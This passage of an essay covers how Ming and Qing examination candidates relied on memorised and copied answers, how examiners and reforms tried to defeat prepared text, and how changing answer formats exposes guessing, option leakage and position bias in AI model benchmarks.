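Li and Yin both passed, so an answer made of stock phrases did not disqualify a candidate, though it may not have helped him either. We would need many failed papers from the same examination to tell, and Wu does not identify any of the papers he prints as failed.

### Eighty rulings

Yang Jisheng, a Ming official who died in 1555, left his family a list of what to memorise for the examinations: a thousand essays, a hundred discourses, a hundred policy answers, fifty memorials (addresses to the throne) and eighty rulings. He also told them to write an essay every day, and three discourses and two policy answers every month. He set no quota for writing rulings, apparently because it was enough to know them.

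Yang's advice to prepare eighty rulings was quite sensible because titles returned so often in his day. The 25 Qing sets covered 53 statutes, so as a rough measure, a candidate with eighty rulings could have prepared for all of them and had 27 to spare, although he would have needed hindsight to choose so well. If examiners had instead picked five statutes at random out of 460, he would have been ready for all five about once in 7,000 examinations.

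Gu Yanwu, whose complaint about the small pool of classical topics is more famous, thought candidates did not even go to this much trouble. He wrote that they copied out old answers, and that each man memorised rulings from only one section of the code, such as personnel or revenue, then exchanged answers with others in the hall. Examiners usually took the five titles from different sections, so a handful of friends could cover them all. Gu said most of the successful papers were alike as a result. A manual printed in 1630 includes a similar complaint that candidates in the same row of cells copied from one another. This makes Gu's charge more credible, though neither source records how many candidates did it.

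To show how far standards had slipped, Gu recalled an incident of 928, when officials noticed that five successful candidates had written identical rulings. The men said they had come across a draft, copied it in a hurry and not realised that the answers were supposed to differ. The court struck them off the list. Gu complained that by his own day candidates had been swapping answers for a century or two and nobody looked into it.

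Gu calls the reliance on statutes upright and proper, which does not fit Wu's reading that he was attacking the use of bare statutes as questions. Gu objected that a boy with a good memory could prepare all the answers in ten days, so the paper could not rank men by talent. If the government had to keep the paper, he wanted examiners to set doubtful cases from current affairs and have candidates decide them under the statutes. That would have restored something like the Tang question, but with a real law to apply.

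### Rulings in a real court

Magistrates had to write a different kind of ruling. Huang Liuhong, a county magistrate of the Kangxi reign (1661–1722), advised colleagues to set out the facts from the testimony and fix the penalty from the code, so that their superiors would not find a gap and send the case back. Liu Heng wanted the magistrate to write his ruling in court and have the parties read it aloud, with clerks reading it to those who could not read.

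Wu gives an example from Chongqing prefecture. In 1877 the wind blew down a large cypress at a temple, and the abbot had it made into coffins and sold them. The local militia claimed the money and won in the lower court. The abbot feared they would take over the temple's property next, so he went to the prefecture and alleged a robbery. The prefect found no evidence of one but excused the abbot because of his fears. He ruled that the trees belonged to the temple, that the monks should protect the old ones nearby but could cut those further off for fuel, and that the militia must discuss payment if they wanted timber for their fort. The ruling contains no allusions. It has the same two parts as an examination answer, a statement of the matter and a decision, but the prefect also had to find out what had happened and devise terms both sides could accept, neither of which the judgment questions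 required.

The court abolished the questions in 1756, when it also made other changes to the second session. Wu attributes the decision to the repeated titles and the government's failure to recruit men who knew the law. This is plausible, but he infers it from the papers and does not quote an edict giving these reasons.

### From the rulings to the essays

Wu bases his case on a small number of quoted papers, although his doctoral dissertation compares answers from 1661, 1664 and 1667 with four collections. The Ming side of the comparison is less secure because the official examination records printed model discourses and memorials but never rulings, so it is unclear where commercial editors got theirs. Wu allows that some of the famous names attached to the answers may be false and that editors may have written the answers. This hardly affects the 1664 comparison, because a candidate could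 learn a forged model as well as a genuine one. But it makes the four answers on signing for a colleague better evidence of what publishers sold than of what those four men wrote in the examination hall.

Weak papers also do not prove that officials were ignorant of the law. *律例本乎聖經* (Chiu Pengsheng, 2013), on Ming and Qing ideas about legal knowledge, describes many scholars and officials who urged the study of law, and a series of works from the late fifteenth to the late eighteenth century that traced the statutes back to the classics. Historians disagree about how much law officials knew. Wu cites Zhang Weiren, who thinks most Qing officials knew little and depended on their private secretaries, and Xu Zhongming, who rates the officials of the Ministry of Justice highly. Both agree that officials who knew the law had learned it outside the examinations.

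The main difficulty in extending Wu's findings to the eight-legged essay is that the judgment questions belonged to the neglected later sessions. These rarely changed a candidate's rank, as Elman also notes in *清代科举与经学的关系* (on the Qing examinations and classical studies). Candidates saved effort on other minor papers too. Hou Meizhen, in *明代鄉會試詔誥表公文考試析論* (on the Ming examinations in document writing), finds that they could choose among three kinds of document but overwhelmingly chose the memorial, and that the manuals narrowed their coverage to match. A candidate might recite a ruling that nobody would read closely and still compose his own essay. But he had far more to gain from memorising good essays, and Yang recommended memorising a thousand of them.

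No study seems to have searched eight-legged essays for reused text, though tools exist for other Chinese writing. *Unsupervised identification of text reuse in early Chinese literature* describes a fully automatic method and checks its results against a reference work compiled by hand. Examination essays would be harder, because two honest candidates writing on the same line would both repeat its words and the approved commentary. A program would have to discount that shared material before counting anything as borrowed.

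So far, the evidence on copied essays consists mostly of assertions. The University of Macau Library's *Collection of Qing Dynasty Imperial Examination Papers* contains handwritten copies of 27 successful essays from around 1900, with marginal notes. The library's description repeats the familiar charge that some candidates passed by copying old essays, but does not match any candidate's paper to an older essay.

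## How examiners tried to detect prepared answers, and what changes of format achieved

An examiner who suspected that an essay was memorised had no index to check it against. He had to recognise it himself, and he had very little time.

### Fifty-six thousand answers in eighteen days

In 1762 the scholar Qian Daxin ran the provincial examination in Hunan and reported the workload to the throne. More than 4,000 candidates had written at least 56,000 answers, and the examiners finished in 18 days. Mizukami Masaharu (2009), who quotes the report in *清代科挙における策問* (on policy questions in the Qing examinations), counts twenty examiners: Qian, his deputy and eighteen associates. If they shared the work equally, each read about 155 answers a day, or one every four and a half minutes for twelve hours.

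The order in which papers were written and read favoured the first session. Candidates finished its essays six days before the policy answers, and the associates read them first and recommended the best to the two chief examiners, who normally chose the graduates from these alone. A rule of 1782 required examiners to finish with the first session before opening the later papers. A year later the court let associates make a late recommendation for good work in the second or third session, but that candidate then had to compete with those already recommended. According to research by Hou Meizhen that Mizukami cites, some examiners gave up on a candidate if the first eight lines of his first essay, or even the first three, did not impress them. A well-rehearsed opening was therefore probably the most useful thing a candidate could prepare.

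Fuge, a nineteenth-century official, thought examiners also had reasons to avoid good policy answers. Only the Four Books essays were sent to the throne and printed, so nobody would notice a fine answer on government. If an answer cited an unfamiliar source, the examiner could not be sure that the candidate had not invented it, and if it discussed politics, it might contain something forbidden. Fuge says that candidates therefore copied out the question and changed the particle that made it a question into one that made it a statement. In 1786 the court set a minimum of 300 characters for a policy answer, the same as the maximum length of a question. By 1851 another official was complaining that men with nothing to say reached the minimum by padding out the question.

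Candidates still had to attend the third session. In 1859 a man whose essays had put him first in his province fell ill, missed that session and failed. Another candidate answered four policy questions superbly, but the examiner laughed and failed him because his answer to the fifth was only six characters, saying in effect that he would not presume to guess.

Two stories in Mizukami's article bear more directly on whether examiners could recognise prepared text. In one, a candidate who knew nothing about astronomy wrote down an essay on geography that he had memorised. He passed, and the comment on his returned paper praised his wide learning, because he had been asked about astronomy and had discussed geography as well. The story may have been embellished. The other comes from a family memoir of Zhou Zhongfu, a bibliographer who was still sitting the provincial examination in the early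 1820s. His policy answers borrowed heavily from Qian Daxin's published writings, and the chief examiner apparently noticed. The borrowing harmed Zhou only because the associate examiner who had recommended him was a relative of Qian's, which led the chief examiner to suspect that it was a secret signal between them. He put Zhou at the top of the reserve list, which was of little use to him.

### Topics that nobody had prepared

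Examiners who could not recognise a memorised essay could try to set a topic for which none existed. Hou Meizhen (2006), in *明清科舉八股小題文研究* (a study of "small-topic" essays), traces two ways of doing this. Small topics were fit for the local tests rather than the provincial and metropolitan ones. They were often short, but some ran to hundreds of characters, and Hou stresses that a topic was small because it was incomplete or awkward. Local examiners began to favour such topics in the Chenghua reign (1465–1487). Cut-and-join topics, made from fragments of the classics, probably appeared when small topics were at their height, in the Wanli reign (1573–1620). According to Hou, examiners used them to prevent topic guessing and plagiarism and to make papers easier to mark.

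The best-known example is a topic that later anecdotes attribute to Yu Yue, education commissioner of Henan in the 1850s. One chapter of the *Analects* ends with a list of titles for a ruler's wife, the last of which is "the ruler's lady". The next chapter opens with "Yang Huo wished to see Confucius". Yang Huo was a steward who had seized power in the state of Lu. Yu is supposed to have joined the last three characters of the first chapter to the first three of the second, giving "the ruler's lady Yang Huo wished". Candidates had to recognise both halves and write an essay that led from court etiquette to a usurper's invitation, which nobody would have prepared in advance. The six characters can also be read as saying that Yang Huo desired the ruler's lady. A censor impeached Yu for cutting up the classics, and he lost his post in 1857.

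This worked because it greatly increased the number of possible topics. A passage of ten clauses offers ten topics if examiners always set a single clause. If they may set any unbroken run of clauses, it offers 55 (10 + 9 + … + 1), and if they may also join two clauses that are not neighbours, it offers another 36. They could also cut in the middle of a clause, as in Yu's topic. A candidate with essays on eight of the ten clauses has an 80% chance of being prepared if examiners set only single clauses, and less than a 9% chance if they use all these methods.

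These topics made recall much less useful, but they mostly tested skill in the form. No ancient author had meant anything by "the ruler's lady Yang Huo wished", so an essay on it could not show that the candidate understood an ancient author's meaning. It showed that he knew the text well enough to place the fragments and was skilled enough to join them. Hou found such topics easier to mark, perhaps because it was obvious at once when a candidate had missed the join.

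Publishers responded with collections of small-topic essays. 文物館週記 describes one from 1892, *Thirty Thousand Selected Small-Topic Essays*, which the Academia Sinica museum owns. One volume lists the topics and another contains the essays, in type so small that the museum displays it with a magnifying glass. If the title is accurate, the collection had about one essay for every two characters of the Four Books. No candidate could memorise that many, but he could look one up if he got the book into the hall, though the title page includes a request not to do so.

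### Examiners who looked for research

Examiners could also use the policy questions to get past prepared essays, if they read the answers. In 1733 the Yongzheng emperor complained that examiners skimmed them. He allowed chief examiners to ask for more time and threatened to hold them responsible for any graduate whose policy answers were nonsense. In the eighteenth century many of the best scholars turned to evidential research, which used early commentaries, ancient pronunciation and inscriptions to establish what the classics had originally said. By the end of the century examiners were setting policy questions on it. Elman gives the example of a question on whether parts of the *Documents* were forgeries. It had no approved answer, so a candidate who had learned only the orthodox commentary had nothing to recite.

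Mizukami collects cases from the Qianlong and Jiaqing reigns (1736–1820) in which policy answers decided the result. In 1780 the examiners in Beijing had put Hong Liangji on the reserve list because his essays lacked proper parallels. The associate examiner responsible for Hong's papers then fell ill, and the colleague who read the third-session papers in his place said that Gu Yanwu had come back to life. The chief examiner agreed, and Hong passed. Four years later, in the metropolitan examination, Ji Yun wanted to rank Hong first for his policy answers. Another official was suspicious because the paper had arrived so late. The two shouted at each other, and a third official settled the quarrel by leaving Hong out.

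Ruan Yuan went furthest, as deputy chief examiner in the metropolitan examination of 1799. He set aside more than 1,300 good policy papers, read them for three days and nights, cut them to 200 in three grades, and only then looked at the essays from the first session. Admirers said that no examination had ever found so many scholars. But if each paper contained five answers, Ruan had only about 40 seconds for each, even if he never slept. In 1804, men who had passed in 1799 were examiners in seven of the sixteen provinces that held examinations, and Mizukami suspects that they marked as Ruan had. In 1805, an edict ordered examiners to read the first-session papers first.

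Mizukami has shown that some examiners used the third session to find learned men who wrote poor eight-legged essays. How often they did so is much less clear, because his cases come mostly from biographies by pupils and friends, who had reason to record successes owed to learning rather than the essay. He accepts that the essay decided most results.

### How candidates imitated research

Once examiners rewarded research, candidates began to prepare for that too. Mizukami (2011), in *清代学術と科挙* ("Qing Study and Imperial Examination"), describes the books they used. Wang Mo had sat the metropolitan examination of 1769, which included a question on dozens of doubtful points in the classics. In 1777 he wrote the preface to a 22-chapter manual on such questions, which he said was the first of its kind. He claimed that a man versed in the classics would understand government, but the opening chapter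 consists of extracts from reference works with no argument. In 1794 examiners asked about an iron certificate that a Tang emperor had granted to a prince and about some miniature gilded pagodas, and few candidates in Zhejiang could answer. Qian Yong, an expert on inscriptions, then wrote a short book on each, and two senior officials contributed prefaces. The Qianlong emperor also provided models. After failing to give policy answers the same weight as the essay, he had examiners publish an anthology of the best ones, with marginal notes on their strengths.

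Some prepared answers had substance. In 1801, while rain kept him from the bookshops in Beijing, Chen Zhan wrote thirty practice answers, largely from memory. The first, on the reckoning of years and hours, draws on several dozen passages from the classics, histories and inscriptions, and Mizukami finds only two titles wrong. Chen clearly had the learning the examiners wanted, but he published the answers, so anyone who memorised them could appear to have it too.

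Candidates also found easier ways to appear learned. They wrote characters in ancient forms, quoted obscure books and even drew the hexagrams of the *Changes*. The court banned obscure characters from outside the Five Classics in 1790, but in 1809 the examiners moved Kong Chuanlun from second place to first partly because he had used so many rare ones. An official still complained about the habit in 1814.

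Zhu Gui, a chief examiner who admired research, inadvertently tested how well these signs worked. In 1790 he hoped to find Hong Liangji's anonymous paper and rank it first. He picked one that disputed several points in the policy questions, then changed his mind in favour of one full of ancient characters. When officials opened the seals, the first paper turned out to be Li Gengyun's and the second Zhu Wenhan's, so Zhu Wenhan came top of the whole examination. Hong was 26th. Zhu Gui had done better in the Jiangnan provincial examination of 1786, when he found an essay based on the old commentaries among the rejected papers and correctly attributed it to Sun Xingyan. He was probably good at recognising a school of scholarship, but this did not tell him which man had written a paper, or whether a man who wrote in ancient characters knew much else. Looking for a particular scholar's paper in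 this way also undermined the anonymity that the red copies were supposed to protect.

Candidates could also work out what Zhu wanted. One of his topics in 1786 was how Confucius behaved at court, and he favoured the interpretation in a study by Jiang Yong. Qian Daxin wrote that the candidates who followed Jiang all passed. Jiao Xun could not sit the examination because he was in mourning, but he wrote an essay when he heard the topic, and it agreed with the published winning papers.

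Learned candidates could fail if the examiner did not recognise their learning. In the 1740s two examiners vowed to pass Hu Tianyou, a noted stylist, but each failed to read the ancient characters in his paper and marked it down. In Zhejiang in 1818, Yang Zhixin explained a line about twisting rope at night as preparation for the next year's silkworms, an explanation that came from the standard Tang commentary on the *Odes*. An associate examiner liked the essay but could not find the source in the commentaries on the *Mencius*. The chief examiner, Wang Yinzhi, was one of the greatest philologists of the age. He could be punished if the source turned out to be invented, and he rejected the paper.

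### Four years without the essay

The court had already tried a more drastic remedy in 1663, when it abolished the eight-legged essay. It did so because it considered the essay irrelevant to government, according to one account, or because of the amount of copying, according to another. The new examination had a first session of five policy questions and a second of two discourses on the classics, a memorial and five judgment questions. Examiners used it for the metropolitan examinations of 1664 and 1667 and the provincial ones of 1666. Huang Ji, a vice-minister of rites, objected that it was too easy and that people would stop studying the sages. The court restored the old system in 1668.

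Mizukami thinks most scholars were glad, since they had practised the essay from childhood. The experiment was too short to show whether policy questions produced better officials, but it showed that candidates still used formulas without the essay. Li Yuanzhi and Yin Xun, for example, wrote their formulaic rulings in the metropolitan examination of 1664.

### Five classics instead of one

The next reformers kept the essay and changed other parts of the examination. In 1744 Shuhede, a vice-minister of war, proposed abolishing the examinations. The Ministry of Rites replied that essays, memorials, rulings and policy answers were all empty and plagiarised because candidates were not held to real learning. If the ministry was right, replacing one kind of paper with another would not help much.

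In 1756 the court replaced the judgment questions and official documents with essays on the Five Classics. It also removed the discourse, but officials protested. One of them, Wu Longjian, warned that candidates would no longer read the Song philosophers whose teaching supported the dynasty. The emperor soon restored the discourse and moved it to the first session, where it stayed until the final revision. For a few years examiners set a different classic at each examination, then required all five in 1793.

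This last change made memorising much less effective. Suppose again that each classic yields 150 likely topics. Under the old rule, a candidate with 120 essays on his chosen classic had about a 41% chance of being ready for all four topics. If he spread the same 120 essays over five classics, 24 on each, his chance of being ready for all five topics would be (24/150)⁵, or about one in 10,000. He would need 600 essays to raise that chance to 33%.

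However, he had little reason to try. The court had meant to revive the study of the Five Classics, but it had moved them out of the session that counted, which was left with only the Four Books essays and a poem. In the nineteenth century the scholar Chen Li complained that candidates put all their effort into Four Books essays and neglected the classics.

### Crowded halls

The Qianlong emperor also tried to reduce the number of candidates. Xu Shibo (2021), in *清代贡院号舍添建活动考论* (on the enlargement of the Qing examination halls), reconstructs this policy from the number of cells in each hall. In 1744 the emperor limited large provinces to 80 candidates for each provincial degree, medium-sized provinces to 60 and small ones to 50. He complained that weak candidates treated the examination as an outing and added to the marking. The limits mostly held during his reign, and Guangxi even planned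 to demolish more than 900 empty cells.

The limits on candidate numbers broke down in the nineteenth century. In 1839 Guangdong admitted 7,100 candidates against a limit of 4,680. The court then granted new quotas in return for contributions to the war against the Taiping rebels. These added almost 5,000 permanent places for licentiates but only 190 for provincial graduates, so more men competed for each provincial degree, and local donors paid for more examination cells. The hall at Nanjing, which served two provinces, grew from about 13,000 cells in 1713 to 20,646 in 1873. If clerks used a tenth of the cells, a full hall would have produced about 260,000 answers, more than four times as many as Qian Daxin had to handle.

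Xu argues that supervision broke down as a result. Roll calls became chaotic, guards searched candidates in name only, and miniature books from Shanghai filled the halls. He documents the growth in examination cells thoroughly but has no measure of cheating. Cheap lithographic printing arrived in the same decades and would have made smuggling easier even in a half-empty hall.

It was a crime to smuggle a book into the examination hall or to send a substitute, but not to memorise the book at home. 文物館週記 describes a plot in Shaanxi in 1825 in which pigeons were to carry the topics out of the hall. Hired writers would compose the essays, and accomplices would throw them back over the wall. Each client carried a cloth bag with a certain number of beads to show which answers were his. One agreed to pay 1,800 taels of silver if he passed and 200 if he did not. Some candidates panicked and burned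 their bags, and inspectors seized the essays as they came over the wall. In Tianjin in 1793, Gao Weiyu entered a prefectural test under the name of a candidate who was ill in bed, but the man who had to vouch for that candidate recognised Gao.

In both cases officials caught people or packages rather than detecting the fraud by reading an essay, and it is hard to see how reading could have exposed it. Li Yinquan, one of the hired writers in Shaanxi, was a poor man who already had a provincial degree, so he would have written a competent new essay on the topic. Guards could not find a memorised essay either, since the candidate carried it in his head, as he was entitled to do.

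### After the eight-legged essay

In August 1901 the court abolished the eight-legged essay again. Li Lin's *從經史八股到政藝策論* ("From classics and eight-legged essays to policy essays", 2012) studies the only two metropolitan examinations held under the new rules, in 1903 and 1904. Candidates now wrote five essays on Chinese political history in the first session, answered five policy questions on foreign government and science in the second, and wrote three ordinary-prose essays on the classics in the third. Because the material was so new, they could apparently bring books. Li infers this from booksellers' memoirs and from the diary of Kong Zhaojin, who came 76th in 1903 and wrote that he looked through his books during the first two sessions but found nothing useful.

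Many candidates relied on *Shiwu tongkao*, a compendium of Western knowledge published in 1897 that ran to about three million characters. Li compares it with the ten foreign-affairs questions and finds relevant chapters for all but the one on police. China had no police service when the book came out. After drawing up a list of more than a hundred essential books for a friend, one man was told that this compendium and one on the classics would be enough for all three sessions.

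The questions also contained much of the information candidates needed to answer them. In one 1904 question, the examiners told candidates that Japan had hired Westerners and grown stronger, while Egypt had hired more than a thousand foreigners and lost control of its finances and courts. They then asked for the advantages and disadvantages of hiring foreigners. Li notes that the question would have been far harder without these facts.

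Zhou Yunliang, who came first in 1903, had to discuss Adam Smith's objections to sending young men abroad to study. He recommended sending students aged twenty to thirty who were well grounded in Confucius and Zhu Xi. He took his opening examples from a book by Zhang Zhidong and quoted Smith word for word from Yan Fu's translation, published the year before. The man in twentieth place quoted it just as exactly. Because books were allowed, exact quotation no longer showed that a candidate had memorised a text, let alone understood it. Zhou's other answers refer to Bacon, Descartes, Bentham and Montesquieu, and Li thinks he was fairly well read. In 1904 the top candidate, Tan Yankai, argued that farmers in Hunan already followed Western principles without knowing it, since the ash they spread on their fields was calcium and their rotting grass was phosphorus.

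The examiners themselves had trained on the eight-legged essay. In 1898 the censor Yu Yinlin had warned that men who knew no mathematics or astronomy would reward whatever looked dazzling and so select braggarts and plagiarists. Zhang Zhidong replied that the reform was hard for candidates but easy for examiners, who could check the answers against books. But the examiners had little time to check. Li calculates that in 1903 and 1904 each of the eighteen associates had about 144 essays a day, or five minutes for each, almost the same as in Hunan in 1762. They had also lost the fixed form, which had let them reject a faulty essay quickly.

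The new first session became as dominant as the old one. Candidates wrote as many answers on foreign affairs as on Chinese history, but the published collections of winning papers contain far fewer on foreign affairs.

| Examination | Chinese political history | Foreign government and science | Classics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 40 | 17 | 9 |
| 1904 | 58 | 11 | 8 |

In a satirical novel that began to appear in 1903, a bookseller copies out a fine answer on the fall of Poland and fails. His customer knows so little about Poland (*Bolan* in Chinese) that he writes one paragraph on *bo* ("wave") and another on *lan* ("orchid"), and he passes. Readers would have recognised in the joke the old habit of dividing any topic into a pair.

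### Rank and service

Li doubts that examiners could rank these papers reliably. Examiners called Yanchang's policy essays "lofty" and "powerful", comments that would have suited the winner, but he came 262nd in 1903. According to a memoir, Tan came first in 1904 because a chief examiner from Hunan wanted his province to have the honour before the examinations ended.

Li also lists 28 graduates of 1903 with their places in the metropolitan examination, the palace examination and a further test for appointments, and sees no clear relation between the three rankings. For the 24 men whose places in the first two are unambiguous, the rank correlation is about −0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is limited evidence against the examinations' reliability, because the list contains only men whose papers survived in one collection. Palace examiners also paid attention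 to handwriting, which the red copies concealed in the metropolitan examination.

A more general problem is that all 28 had passed. About 6,000 men sat the metropolitan examination of 1903 and about 300 succeeded. If the results of two tests correlate at 0.5 across all the candidates, with scores spread in the usual bell curve, the correlation falls to about 0.2 among the top 5% on the first test, because their scores on that test are so similar. In a sample of 24, a correlation that weak could easily disappear. The examination might therefore have separated the best 300 from the rest reasonably well while ranking those 300 almost arbitrarily.

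The same problem would affect any attempt to test how well the examination served its real purpose. No study seems to have compared examination rank with later performance in office. Historians could try to make the comparison from personnel records, but only graduates would appear there in sufficient numbers, and nobody can know how the thousands who failed would have governed. Rank also helped to decide a man's first post, and the highest-placed graduates had the best chance of entering the Hanlin Academy, so if they rose further, this might reflect their ability or merely their head start.

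## Experiments that change the answer format and keep the question

Evaluators can ask an AI model the same question in different formats as often as they like, because every new session starts from the same state. If they change only the format, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the format. Nobody could run this test on a Qing candidate, because after answering a question in an eight-legged essay, he would remember that attempt when answering it again in plain speech.

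Such an experiment does not show how the model came to depend on the format. A model might favour option A because its developer drilled it on multiple-choice tests, or because of a chance pattern in the text it learned from. Researchers have to train models themselves to tell these causes apart.

### The correction for guessing

Evaluators have a standard way to remove lucky guesses from a multiple-choice score. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and has memorised no letters, the earlier formula for its expected score on four-option questions reduces to

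*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

An evaluator can calculate *k* from the score *s* as *k* = (4*s* − 1) / 3. A score of 70% implies that the model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 25% implies that it can answer none. With *n* options instead of four, the formula is *k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about how AI models train, gives the formula some support. It asked four models the same questions with two, three, five and ten options, and the formula closely fitted all four models' scores. The fit looks slightly better than it is because it also includes questions with a single option, where the actual and predicted scores must both be 100%.

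The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question unaided or guesses at random among all the options. Suppose instead that it can answer 40% of the questions unaided and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. It will guess right on half of those, so its score is again 70% and the correction again gives 60%. The corrected score is one and a half times what it should be, because seeing the options helped the model guess.

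### Answering without the question

The simplest way to test whether the options give away the answer is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a short description). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always picking the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people had written the correct endings and an AI model had written the wrong ones.

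Memorization did not seem to explain these results. The researchers also gave the models the question with blank options, or with four copies of the correct option. A model that had memorized the letter of the correct answer should still have produced it, but the models hardly beat the baseline.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question has sometimes inferred it from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it has worked out that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 guess the missing ARC question before answering it. They examined 43 cases where the model then chose the correct option and its guessed question made sense with the options. In 42% of them, the guess had the same meaning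 as the real question.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options give away by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers without seeing the questions. On items it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they seem to have made the right ones easier to spot. Without the training, the same model scored only 23% from MMLU-Pro's options. The 41% therefore shows what a model could score if trained to exploit the options, and a model taking the test normally may rely on them much less.

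The newest test of this kind, Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), used 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine had published for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, slightly below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%, also from the options alone. After the correction for guessing, GPT-5.6's score would imply that it knew 35% of the answers.

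Ovcharov tried eighteen other models on the filtered set, and only four scored much higher than their preference for certain answer letters would explain. That preference, rather than a small leak, can explain Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29%, because it chose A 92% of the time and A was correct in 29% of the questions. The strongest models extracted the most, so a test that is safe against today's models may not be safe against later ones.

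These models may have seen the published questions in training. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model to supply it, because an examiner's invented wording can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the published questions. But it did no better than usual on the questions in those cases when it was shown only the options.

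Legal knowledge is a more likely explanation. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is to perform "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first phrase without the question. Recognising it is a real ability, though a judge also has to work out which rule applies to the case. Ovcharov found no leak in the four-option questions of LEXam, a benchmark built from law examinations. Their options have forms such as "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question.

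### Moving the correct answer

The position and label of an option should make no difference to a model that knows the answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this on 20 models and three benchmarks in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Moving every correct MMLU answer to A raised Llama 30B's score from 53% to 68%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than Llama 30B with the original order, but three points lower with every correct answer at A.

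Replacing the letters with numbers made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences, but removing the labels made its choices much more even. Zheng and colleagues therefore attributed the preferences more to the labels than to the positions. They also found that models of the same family, trained on the same data, did not consistently share a preference. This makes it unlikely that anyone had taught them to favour a particular letter, even by accident.

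In newer models, an option's position may matter more than its label. Ovcharov found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it had to answer without the question, chose the first option only about 9% of the time, whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Its score ranged from 12% when the correct answer came first to 65% when it came last.

Current models are much steadier when the question is included. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) again moved the correct MMLU answers from A to D. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by up to 57 points. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 varied by about 2 to 8 points, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly varied at all when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.2 varied by less than 4 points in English but by 21 on a sample of the same questions in Chinese.

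Ku (2026) reports in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that shuffling the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test made no meaningful difference to how leading reasoning models performed. But these models already answered at least 97% of the questions correctly, so their scores had little room to vary.

On harder questions, a model's average score can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other models 1,700 questions with the options in eight different orders. When the options were reversed, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, so its score barely changed. Over all eight orders, it missed at least once 11% of the questions it had answered correctly the first time.

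Order explains only part of this. As a control, the researchers asked every question eight times in the original order, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 18% of them. Across the six general-purpose models tested, reordering raised the share of changed answers by 2 to 7 percentage points above the control level. A study that counts changed answers without such a control will overstate the effect of order.

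Option order had a much larger effect on Jev, a commercial model built specifically to choose among options. When the order stayed the same, Jev was more consistent than any of the other six models, but reordering raised its share of changed answers by 26 points. An evaluator who only repeated the question would have thought Jev the most reliable of the group.

### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options eliminates leaks, letter preferences and lucky guesses. It also makes the task harder, because the model must produce an answer instead of recognising one. Part of any fall in the score may therefore reflect a real difference between these two abilities.

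Free answers also need a different scorer. Chandak and colleagues had an AI model compare each response with the reference answer, and found that the model agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. They dropped more than half of the questions, keeping only those that people judged specific enough to answer without the options. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%. Among the 17 models, some open models that had done well on multiple choice dropped several places in the ranking, while some of OpenAI's smaller chat models moved up.

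Three studies from 2026 make the same comparison on newer models and give enough detail to separate out the effect of guessing. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses GPQA Diamond again. *ORQA* (2026) uses 480 professional-knowledge questions with six options each. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 670 calculations in atmospheric science, presented either with four options or with an instruction to write a program that computes the answer.

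| Questions and models | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Professional knowledge, three leading models | 78–80% | 74–76% | 71–73% |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |

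Luck explains most of the fall in the average GPQA score (11 of the 15 points) and about half of the fall on the professional questions. It explains much less of the fall for the best GPQA model, and very little of Gemini's fall on atmospheric science, even though computed answers in the table count as correct if they are within 20% of the correct value.

Some of the gap in atmospheric science came from bad answer keys. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates behind the questions. Without these templates, the gap after correcting for guessing was still 12 to 27 points across the six models. The responses suggest one reason for the remaining gap. A model would often calculate the same wrong value in both formats, but when it had options it picked the nearest one and could get credit despite the error. Sometimes it even wrote that its own result was not on the list.

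Scores can fall further when the answer is a name or setting that a model has to recall exactly. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical scanners, the leading models' scores fell by about 36 points, to around 60%, when the answer options were removed. On questions about operating one manufacturer's machines, scores fell from about 90% to between 14% and 30%. Guessing cannot explain much of that drop. But a technician who recognises the right menu item on the screen may be competent, so which score better reflects the competence being tested depends on whether the job involves choosing from a menu.

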